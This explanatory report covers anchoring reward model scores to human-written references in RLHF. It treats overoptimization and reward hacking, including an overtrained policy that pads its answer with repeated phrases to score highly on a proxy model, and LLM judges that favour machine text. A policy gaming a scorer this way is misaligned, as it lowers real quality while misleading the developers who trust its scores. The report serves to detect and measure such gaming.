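# Using human-written reference text to calibrate and audit reward model scores

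## What a reward model score means and why it needs an anchor

A reward model is a neural network that gives text a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two texts is better, then train a language model to write text that scores higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become one of the main ways of steering what language models write. The scores have no natural zero, so nobody can tell from a score of 3 alone whether a text is good. Training can also raise the score without improving the text. A partial remedy for both problems is to have the same reward model score a text that a person wrote for the same task, and to compare every other score with that one.

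### From human comparisons to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a language model as a policy: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new situation is the old text with that token added. This setting lacks a reward. No rules determine whether a summary is good in the way the rules of Go determine who has won, so developers have to learn the reward from human data.

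*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method at OpenAI to summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The post is the prompt, the text that the policy receives. The response is the text the policy writes back, here a summary of a few short sentences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions of every kind and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

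Both projects began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. Stiennon and colleagues used the summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers. This stage produces the starting model.

Next, labellers compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues showed them two at a time; Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank four to nine, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. These judgments are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60 to 75% as the typical range. The reward model trained on the comparisons is usually a language model with its last layer replaced.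 The new layer produces a single number for the prompt and response together, instead of a probability for every possible next token.

In the final stage the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward whatever scored well. No person needs to read these responses. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model:

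training reward = r(response) − β × log( P_policy(response) / P_start(response) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly the formula penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.3 points, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

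### What the formula fixes and what it leaves open

The link between scores and human choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for items judged in pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, treats it as the canonical way to build a reward model. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

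When the scores are equal, the probability that a labeller picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point, 88% if A leads by 2 and 95% if A leads by 3. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks A.

Training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

If the preferred response already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the next update moves the two scores in the right direction. Only the difference between two scores on one prompt enters either formula, so any constant added to both drops out. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as in this made-up case:

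| Prompt | Constant added | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the beach post | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Name a generous company | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Summarize the beach post | −5 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 88% |
| Name a generous company | +4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 73% |

The first two rows and the last two describe two different reward models. The better summary has the highest score of the four responses in one model, while both summaries score below both answers about companies in the other. No labeller compared a summary with an answer about companies, so both models fit any amount of this comparison data equally well, and the data can't show which is right.

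Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the point formally. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions make the same predictions about preferences. They also prove that such functions lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. The second proof turns on the form of that policy. It gives each response a probability proportional to

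P_start(response) × e^( r(response) / β )

Adding a constant c to every score on a prompt multiplies each of these terms by the same factor, e^(c/β), which cancels when the terms are rescaled to add up to 1. So neither reinforcement learning nor reward model training needs a zero point for the scores, and neither provides one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". Averages have the same problem. The difference between two policies' average scores is informative if they answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel. If they answer different prompts, the difference may reflect only the constants. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that, without common anchors, a low average score on a prompt does not show that the prompt is hard.

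Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but rescaling the scores does not. Doubling every score would turn a lead of 2 into a lead of 4, and raise the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response from 88% to 98%. The comparisons therefore constrain the spread of the scores, at least for the kind of responses that labellers saw.

In practice, the constants are not pure noise. A reward model is one network with shared weights, so what it learns about quality on one prompt may carry over to another, even though its loss does not require this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) checked this in *Poolwise* using HelpSteer, a set of prompts with four rated responses each. Prompts whose responses had higher average human ratings also tended to have higher average model scores, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58. On HelpSteer2, human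 ratings hardly varied from one prompt to the next, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. Half of those models were trained on ratings rather than pairs, so the pairwise loss does not fully explain this variation. Raw scores therefore carry some information across prompts, mixed with a large amount of variation that has no counterpart in the human ratings.

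### Higher scores, worse text

The missing zero matters more because a rising score means better text only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. Policies that had moved slightly from the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. Labellers preferred the summaries of policies that had moved further less often than the reward model predicted, and for the policies that had moved furthest, the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

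Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score still goes with better text. Hiring labellers for every stage of every run is expensive, so researchers often study overoptimization with a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers. It labels pairs of responses, a much smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gold model can then score the policy at every step.

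*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from such an experiment. The gold model, which had learned from human preferences, had 7 billion parameters, the proxy had 70 million, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The proxy's score climbed throughout training, while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the overtrained policy named none. It wrote a few stiff sentences on how companies ought to behave, then repeated phrases like "ensure integrity and quality and ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance" for many lines. The proxy gave this text a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

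The answer is obviously bad, but you can't tell that from the two scores alone. Each model has its own arbitrary zero, so 7.1 on one scale can't be compared with −0.9 on the other. The stronger evidence is that one curve rose while the other fell as the same policy trained.

Proxy exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, means gaining score through features that the scorer rewards but people do not value. The term describes how the policy earned its 7.1, not how long it trained. The features are often ordinary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists length, formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user among them. These tend to accompany good answers in the training comparisons but are easier to produce than a good answer. A policy can start padding its responses early in training, while they are still improving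 in other ways, so exploitation can begin before overoptimization does.

The KL penalty slows both down. In experiments with deliberately noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the penalty could eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model, but only when it was strong enough to noticeably reduce the quality of the final policy. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A policy can move a long way by improving or by degenerating, so the penalty doesn't show how good the text is.

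### A person's answer to the same prompt

Suppose someone had also answered the question about the company, in one plain sentence naming a firm and the charity it funds. Suppose too that the proxy gives this sentence 2 and the gold model gives it 1 (both figures are invented). The policy's text is then 5.1 points above the human answer on the proxy's scale and 1.9 points below it on the gold model's. These differences are meaningful because the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into preference probabilities. The proxy implies a 99% chance that a labeller would prefer the policy's text to the human answer, and the gold model implies a 13% chance.

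A human reference is a response that a person wrote to the same prompt the policy answers. The reference gap is the policy's score minus the reference's score. Both responses must answer the same prompt so that the unknown constant in that prompt's scores cancels. The gaps across many prompts give a predicted win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the scorer implies that people would prefer the policy's response. Labellers who don't know which response is which can provide an observed win rate for comparison.

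Human-written references have three uses. They can fix the zero point of the scale, as when Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. shifted their reward models' scores so that human-written responses averaged 0. They can set a target or limit in training, so that the policy gains little or nothing by scoring above the human-written text. They can also help flag policies to check, on the reasoning that a policy scoring far above the human reference deserves a closer look.

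In this report, "reference" means human-written text, but much of the literature uses the word differently. The "reference policy" of Rafailov and colleagues and the "reference model" of Wang and colleagues are the starting model from which the KL penalty measures distance. The "reference responses" of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski are samples from other language models. Only the "reference summaries" of Stiennon and colleagues are human-written.

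The summaries of the beach post show why the alarm is hard to interpret. The user's own 21-word summary calls the outing a first date after three years in a relationship, which could suggest a breakup that the post never mentions. The trained policy's 28-word summary calls it a first ever date, as the post does, and includes the bicycles. A reward model that scored the policy's version higher might be responding to its accuracy, or just as easily to its seven extra words. When labellers improved summaries by shortening them, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. The reference gap would be the same number in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether a policy that outscores people writes better than they do or has only learned what the scorer rewards.

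## Choosing and matching the human references

The reference gap depends as much on the human text as on the policy's output. A weak reference lowers the anchor and makes every policy look better than it is. Anyone building a reference set therefore has to decide who writes the references, which prompts they write for, what instructions they get, and how many people write for each prompt.

### Writers, prompts and instructions

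The cheapest references are texts that already exist. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary labelled "TL;DR". They removed duplicates, follow-up posts, posts on certain sensitive topics, posts longer than 512 tokens and posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, which left 287,790. They then dropped posts whose summaries were too profane or fell outside 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5%.

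The summary filters raised the human average used as the anchor by roughly 0.3 points, because they removed 57% of the posts and the reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average than the ones that stayed. The choice of forums also affects this average, which mostly reflects summaries of relationship problems because about two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships.

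People who summarise their own posts are unusual reference writers, and some write little more than notes. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit experiment with public models. They show a post from a man who has fallen in love with a friend while living with his girlfriend. His own summary begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". Their reward model gave this summary −1.7. It gave 2.9 to a trained policy's summary, which used fuller phrases and ended with his plea for advice. The gap of about 4.5 points implies a 99% chance that a labeller would prefer the policy's version, but a reference this sparse is easy to beat.

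An author also knows things that the post leaves out. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate accuracy, they capped the rating at 5 out of 7 for any summary with a detail, however small, that the post did not mention. A true detail that the author added from memory would therefore count against the summary.

Paid writers cost more but follow instructions. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelancers with experience writing blog posts or product descriptions, after a trial round of summarizing five articles. For each of 100 news articles, three of them wrote a summary of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. At $4 per summary, the 300 texts cost about $1,200. This anchor sets a higher bar than the average Reddit user because it represents a competent professional who passed a test.

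References written by domain experts are even harder to beat, especially when other experts review them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had specialists with at least five years of experience draft the reference answers, and at least two other experts reviewed each draft for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so each answer reflects the work of at least three people.

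How prompts are selected can bias the comparison between models and people. In the project that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes, experts rated existing models' responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable, discarded any prompt for which all the responses were satisfactory, and wrote their own responses only for the rest. This makes sense for training data, which should cover what models do badly. But using these prompts and responses as an anchor would make similar models look worse against people than they would on everyday questions.

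Selecting among human texts has a similar effect. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) uses a dataset that Cheng and colleagues assembled to study flattery in chatbots. The dataset has 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with one crowdsourced reply, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each with its highest-rated comment. Because the top comment was selected from many and the crowdsourced reply was one person's attempt, a policy of constant quality could score above the human reference on the advice requests and below it on the forum posts.

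Instructions affect how much writers differ. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several people's summaries of the same document in three datasets. The summaries were most alike in GUMSum, which has five summaries for each of 48 documents from 12 genres. The researchers suspect its strict writing guidelines are the reason.

### What has to match

The policy and the human writer should work from the same prompt and information, with the same length limit, format and purpose. Sharing a prompt makes their scores comparable, but any other mismatch affects the reference gap and looks like a difference in quality.

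Reference texts taken from the web can easily contain information that the source text lacks. XSum, a popular dataset of BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as its summary and removes that sentence from the article. A journalist who gives the year or a person's full name in the opening may never repeat it, so the summary can contain facts missing from the remaining text.

Length limits only help if the human and model texts end up at similar lengths. Zhang and colleagues first limited the number of sentences, but the writers' summaries varied widely in length. They then switched to a word limit, which the language model, a version of InstructGPT, kept exceeding; when asked for 25 words, it wrote about 50. In the final comparison, the instructions differed but the lengths were similar, averaging 53.2 words for the human summaries and 52.0 for the model's.

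A shared range of 24 to 48 tokens did not fully control for length in the Reddit data, because the trained policies wrote toward its upper end. Stiennon and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeller's choice from which policies wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of their length ratio. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the preference at equal length.

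A minimum length can badly skew the human sample toward people who write unusually long responses. In *The Deontic Gap*, one such threshold kept 99.6% of the models' responses but only 54% of the human ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) instead cuts both human and machine texts at the first sentence ending after 400 tokens, with a maximum of 440. This keeps short texts in the sample, but a cut text may lack its ending, which a scorer that judges whole responses could penalize.

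The texts used to train the reward model also matter. Huang and colleagues found that responses in the Reddit comparison data are up to 169 tokens long, while the references are at most 53. (This is the original 48-token limit, counted with a different tokenizer.) The reward model was therefore trained on some summaries three times as long as any reference it would later score.

A text's format includes details that readers don't see. Huang and colleagues' reward model produces a score after every token, but because of how it was trained, only the score at a special end-of-text marker is meaningful. In one example, the score was −1.83 after the last word, 0.24 after the question mark that followed, and 0.65 at the marker. A developer who forgets to add this marker to the human references will compare a valid score with a meaningless one.

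The human experts and the policy should also follow the same formatting rules. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, experts wrote neutral prose of 150 to 400 words, without the bullet points and headings typical of chatbots. That is sensible for comparing the content of answers, but if the policy may use bullet points and they raise the score, the reference gap will include a bonus for bullet points. Either the policy should have to write plain prose or the experts should be free to format their answers.

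Human references should match model outputs only on the terms of the task. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers had the same assignment as the model, and nobody told them to rephrase the articles. They did so anyway, and the stretches they copied averaged about 2 words, compared with 12 for the model. Forcing the two to match would remove a real difference in how the people and the model wrote, which is part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

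### How poor references spoil the anchor

Human references written for a different purpose can score worse than a trivial alternative, as they did in CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles. Its references are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites printed with their articles. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate these highlights and the first three sentences of each article on a scale from 1 to 7. The highlights averaged 5.54 and the first three sentences 6.23.

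Length explains much of this difference, since the three sentences were about 50% longer. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. To find out why, Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 cases. Labellers had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher in 20 of them, and the highlights higher by a similar margin in only 7. In the 20 cases where the opening sentences were rated higher, 13 of the highlights left out a key point of the article, often because the editor wrote for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten of the 20 added information that the article did not contain.

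If a reward model's scores matched these labellers' preferences, a program that copied three sentences would score above the human reference and trigger a false alarm for exploitation. The same references would also set the scale's zero too low, and a policy trained to match them would gain little reward by improving on a flawed bullet list.

Several teams have checked by hand how often popular references contain material that the source text does not support:

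| References | Where they come from | Sample | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, checked by Maynez and colleagues | Opening sentences of BBC articles | 500 summaries | 76.9% |
| XSum, checked by Tejaswin and colleagues | Opening sentences of BBC articles | 200 summaries | 55% |
| Gigaword, checked by Tejaswin and colleagues | News headlines | 200 summaries | 44.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail, checked by Tejaswin and colleagues | Highlights on news sites | 200 summaries | 18% |

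The two XSum figures differ because the papers counted different things. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary if all three trained annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (Tejaswin, Naik and Liu, 2021) looked for missing names, dates or concepts, and for references that were incomplete or irrelevant. For example, one Gigaword article about a rugby match has the reference "London testing, please ignore."

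A statement that the source does not support may still be true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. Some apparent errors also arise when software extracts the text. In *OARelatedWork* (2024), a dataset of literature reviews from scientific papers, annotators could not verify 23 of 121 human-written statements. Missing citations accounted for 7 of these and extraction errors for 6, leaving 10 with no basis in the source material.

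A scorer that checks a summary against the article may penalize an unsupported statement even when it is true, which lowers the human average for reasons unrelated to writing quality. New references can fix much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged 93% of the freelancers' summaries faithful to the article, compared with 84% of the existing CNN/DailyMail references and 37% of the XSum references. Reading about a hundred references before using them would reveal problems on this scale.

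### References that the models have already seen

Even a good reference may not be an independent measure if the policy or the scorer was trained on it. This leakage could have happened in several ways in the Reddit experiment. The starting model was trained to imitate the training references, so a policy that scores close to one of them may partly be repeating it. Human references also appeared in about 44% of the comparisons used to train the final reward models, and that training raised the winners' scores and lowered the losers'. Both reward models were trained for a single pass over the data, which limits how much they could memorize.

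It is better to hold out some prompts and their references from every stage of training than to remove human-written text from the comparisons altogether, because a reward model that has never seen such text may score it badly. Even held-out texts become less reliable as a test if developers repeatedly use them to choose between models. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 of their held-out posts for such choices and excluded those posts from the final evaluations.

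Huang and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the average score of the references used to fine-tune their starting model, and they built the reward model from that same model. Averaging the scores of held-out references separately would be a simple check. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the reward model may be scoring texts used in fine-tuning differently from new ones.

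Holding texts out doesn't prevent a model from having seen them in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on a huge collection that included crawled web pages, which could have included Reddit posts because they are public. Casola and colleagues saw no signs that their models had memorized the summarization datasets, but note that only controlled experiments could show whether they had.

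*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* uses only human texts from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to avoid machine-written text that passes as human. But texts that old have had the most time to enter pretraining data. Texts published after a model's training data ended, such as recent novels, avoid that problem, but their writers may have used a chatbot. Newly commissioned texts can avoid both problems if the writers work without AI help and the developer keeps the texts private. Zhang and colleagues published theirs, so later models may have trained on them.

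### How many prompts and how many writers

An average over a sample of references is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is

standard error = SD / √n

where n is the number of prompts, with one reference each, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. On their validation data, Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.9 points for reward models of three sizes. If reference scores vary by 1.9 points, the estimates look like this:

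| Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin | An even match could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.38 | ±0.74 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.19 | ±0.37 | 59% |
| 400 | 0.10 | ±0.19 | 55% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | ±0.07 | 52% |

The last column shows the margin as a preference probability, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. With 100 references, a policy that is only as good as people could appear to have a 59% win rate because of sampling error. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

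An audit's precision depends on the SD of the reference gaps, which pairing the texts by prompt can reduce. Suppose policy and human scores both have an SD of 1.9. If the scores are uncorrelated, the gaps have an SD of 2.7. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the SD of the gaps is only 1.2, and the audit needs a fifth as many prompts for the same precision.

With a fixed budget, covering more prompts gives a more precise average than collecting several references per prompt, because texts on the same prompt share whatever is unusual about it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attributed 34 to 64% of the variance in scores for model-written responses to the prompts. If the split is similar for human references, with half the variance from prompts and half from writers, 300 references on 300 prompts give a standard error of 0.11, while three references on each of 100 prompts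 give 0.16.

With only one writer per prompt, however, we can't tell how much people differ on the same task. Suppose that five people summarize the beach post and score −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and that the policy scores 1.8 (all invented). If the only reference came from the first writer, the gap would be 2.8 points and the predicted preference for the policy 94%. Against the fifth writer, the gap would be −0.2 and the preference 45%. The five scores together show that the policy is above the human average but within the human range. A limit on the training reward based on a single reference would be just as arbitrary, since it would depend on which of the five people wrote it.

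Human summaries of the same article vary widely in wording. Casola and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, to compare each person's summary of a news article with the other people's summaries. The highest and lowest human scores for the same article differed by about 35 points on average, while scores for summaries from different systems differed by less than 20. When they ranked summarization systems by overlap with one randomly chosen reference, the order changed considerably depending on the reference. Some versions of ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references per article to become as stable as BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was with one. These numbers do not carry over to reward scores, because a reward model never compares a response with a reference, but they do show that one person's text is a poor guide to what other people would write.

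Extra references generated by a language model would be cheap, but they would make the human range look too narrow. Casola and colleagues found that summaries from different models resemble one another more than summaries from different people do.

With several writers, the developer also has to choose whether the average writer or the best one is the reference. If scores on a prompt follow a bell curve with an SD of 1.3, the best of five texts will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. A policy that matched the best writer would be predicted to be preferred over the average one 82% of the time.

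## Testing whether the scorer treats human writing fairly

A scorer may give human writing low scores because of its style. An ordinary model would then outscore people without being trained against that scorer, and the anchor would be too low, just as it is with poor references. Some scorers, including some translation metrics, have this problem, so developers should test for it before relying on an anchor.

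### Comparing the scorer with blind readers

The test uses two texts for each prompt, the human reference and a response from an ordinary model. The starting model is a good choice because nobody has yet trained it to raise this scorer's ratings. Those ratings give the model's predicted win rate against the references. The observed win rate comes from readers who choose between the same two texts without knowing who wrote them. If the scorer is fair, the two rates are similar, whatever their level. If both are 65%, the model writes better than the people who supplied the references.

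For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between predicted and observed win rates into reward points. Suppose the machine text's predicted win rate is 70% and its observed rate is 50%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and those of 50% are 0, so the reward model favors the machine text by about 0.85 points. This figure is approximate because the score gaps vary from prompt to prompt. Chance alone can move the observed rate by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 pairs, and by about 5 with 400 pairs.

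In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had each model write its own text about each one. For products, the models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they received everything except the abstract, and for films, only the title and year. Each model then saw a human text and a machine text, in both orders, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written each text, but the machine texts they saw were only by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

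| Items | Machine writer | People chose machine text | Models chose machine text | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 2.7 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 1.6 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 0.8 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | 0.0 |

The product descriptions are the clearest case of unfairness because people usually preferred the human text, while the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so much of the models' preference there may be justified, and the 78% alone would overstate the bias. An earlier version of the paper, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for abstracts inconclusive for this reason.

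The human baseline comes from only six assistants for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues describe this part of the study as preliminary. In the 2024 version, the assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstract 114 times and the human one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. GPT-3.5's share is 46% if ties count and 53% if they don't, so the rule for ties decides which side appears to win. Developers should set that rule before they collect votes. The experiment also asked for a choice between products rather than between texts, so the size of the bias may not carry over to a scorer that grades writing.

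The order of the texts can also hide a bias. A judge that always picked the first text would choose machine writing exactly half the time once both orders were averaged, so it would look fair. GPT-4 picked the first film it saw 73% of the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items in the 27 runs with recorded positions. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, it chose them over the human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where both orders gave the same answer. Both figures are worth reporting.

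Yu wrote a letter in the same journal about the wider implications of the bias reported in the published paper, and a reply followed about the datasets, the human judges and future tests. In a reanalysis, Żatuchin accepts the main result and examines the narrower question of whether models favor their own text in particular. If they do, a developer could avoid the problem by using a scorer and a policy from different companies.

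This would probably not help much. On products, the models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time, and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Żatuchin then combined all three kinds of item, 21,828 valid choices, and adjusted for how much the judges as a group liked each writer's text and how much each judge favored machine text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers as if each pair were the same model. Seventeen gave a preference at least as large.

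This analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a premium that large is unlikely, but the analysis could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also cites Awuni and colleagues, who found in a different setting that judges favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in the question, through a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The preference that all five models shared was much larger than any of these own-family effects. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin, drawing on Wataoka and colleagues, suggests this may be because language models give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it.

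### Rubrics optimized on expert writing

Newer judges still prefer machine text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, took well-written computer science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion, one section at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then wrote the missing section at about the original length, and the same two models compared the machine version with the original. When asked simply which version was better, with each pair shown in both orders, they preferred the machine text in 63.5 to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it.

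Using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge scores one by one, made this worse. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write instructions for producing a rubric for any given paper, and judges using these rubrics scored the machine text higher 100% of the time. This seems to be because the rubrics listed the specific claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Such a list favors a model that summarizes the whole paper in its introduction over an author who leaves details for later sections.

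The fairness test also needs blind votes on the same pairs, which Li and colleagues didn't collect. They assumed that the published section was better. That is plausible for papers selected for good writing, but a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, selected these papers as the 13 highest-rated of 400. Laurito and colleagues' human assistants preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals 61% of the time, so expert authorship doesn't guarantee that readers will prefer the human version.

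To correct the judges, Li and colleagues optimized the instructions that generate the rubrics. They used 32 sections from eight papers for this and held out 20 sections from five others. Each round works as follows:

1. Muse Spark 1.1 reads a paper without the missing section and writes a rubric of four to six criteria, following the current instructions.
2. It scores the human section and a machine-written one from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and reduces it if the text is much too short or too long.
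3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, receives the average scores and a short explanation for each example, starting with those where the machine text won by most.
4. Kimi K2.6 rewrites the instructions to increase the human lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It never sees the held-out papers, and a length cap stops it from piling up rules.

At first the machine text scored 4.2 points higher than the human text on the held-out sections. By the fifth round the human text scored 2.76 points higher. Most of this change came from the machine text, whose average fell by almost 5 points, while the human average rose by 1.6. The 2.76-point lead is the best of seven rounds on only five papers, so it is probably somewhat too high.

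The final instructions give the most weight to whether a section keeps to its purpose. A single detail that belongs elsewhere caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10, and leaving out central facts counts as good judgment. Some of this is sensible advice that many editors would recognize, but the instructions also say that an abstract may report broad gains and not exact results. Żatuchin's abstract would lose points for its many sample sizes, intervals and p-values, although many scientists would consider it informative.

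### Whether such a scorer still measures quality

The optimization rewards any criterion that separates human from machine text, so it could find criteria that detect authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the criteria it found measure quality at least partly. One is that the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones. It is not obvious why a scorer that detected only human authorship would produce this pattern. However, the project measured writing quality with ratings from Muse Spark 1.1, so the result shows agreement between two automatic judgments.

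The blind comparisons are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the optimized rubrics and compared its writing with that of the untrained version. The researchers preferred the trained model 16 to 2 on sections from their own papers and 19 to 1 on continuations of published stories. This suggests the rubrics reward something that readers value. But the researchers were the only readers, and they didn't compare the trained model's writing with the human originals, so the experiment can't show whether the rubrics score human writing at the right level.

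The scores on successive rubrics suggest that gains on one rubric don't carry over to another. After the first round of training, Li and colleagues optimized a second rubric against the trained model, then trained again and optimized a third. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the first round brought the model to 11.0 on the rubric it had trained on. On the second rubric, its score fell from 10.4 before any training to 7.0 after the first round. A developer who looked only at the first rubric would have concluded that the model now wrote better than the experts.

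The second rubric exposed the faults of the model it was optimized against, but eight of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored above 10 on it, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B. A rubric that corrects the bias for one model's style may not correct it for another's, so Li and colleagues rank models by their lowest score across all three rubrics.

Two smaller results support the same conclusion. When the model that writes the rubric is given the human section, the human lead on held-out papers grows from 1.35 to 2.51 points, because the rubric can then reward whatever that section contains. In the story task, training on the rubric raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text. Adding a reward for matching countable features of the human reference brought the average down to about 20, but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without that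 reward, so it did not reflect a large change in style.

The result also depends on the judge that applies the rubric. Averaged over the optimized rubrics, the strongest judges scored the human text higher on all three tasks, but the judge Qwen3.5-27B scored machine text higher on two of them, stories and Wikipedia sections. Developers therefore have to repeat the fairness test whenever they change the rubric or the judge.

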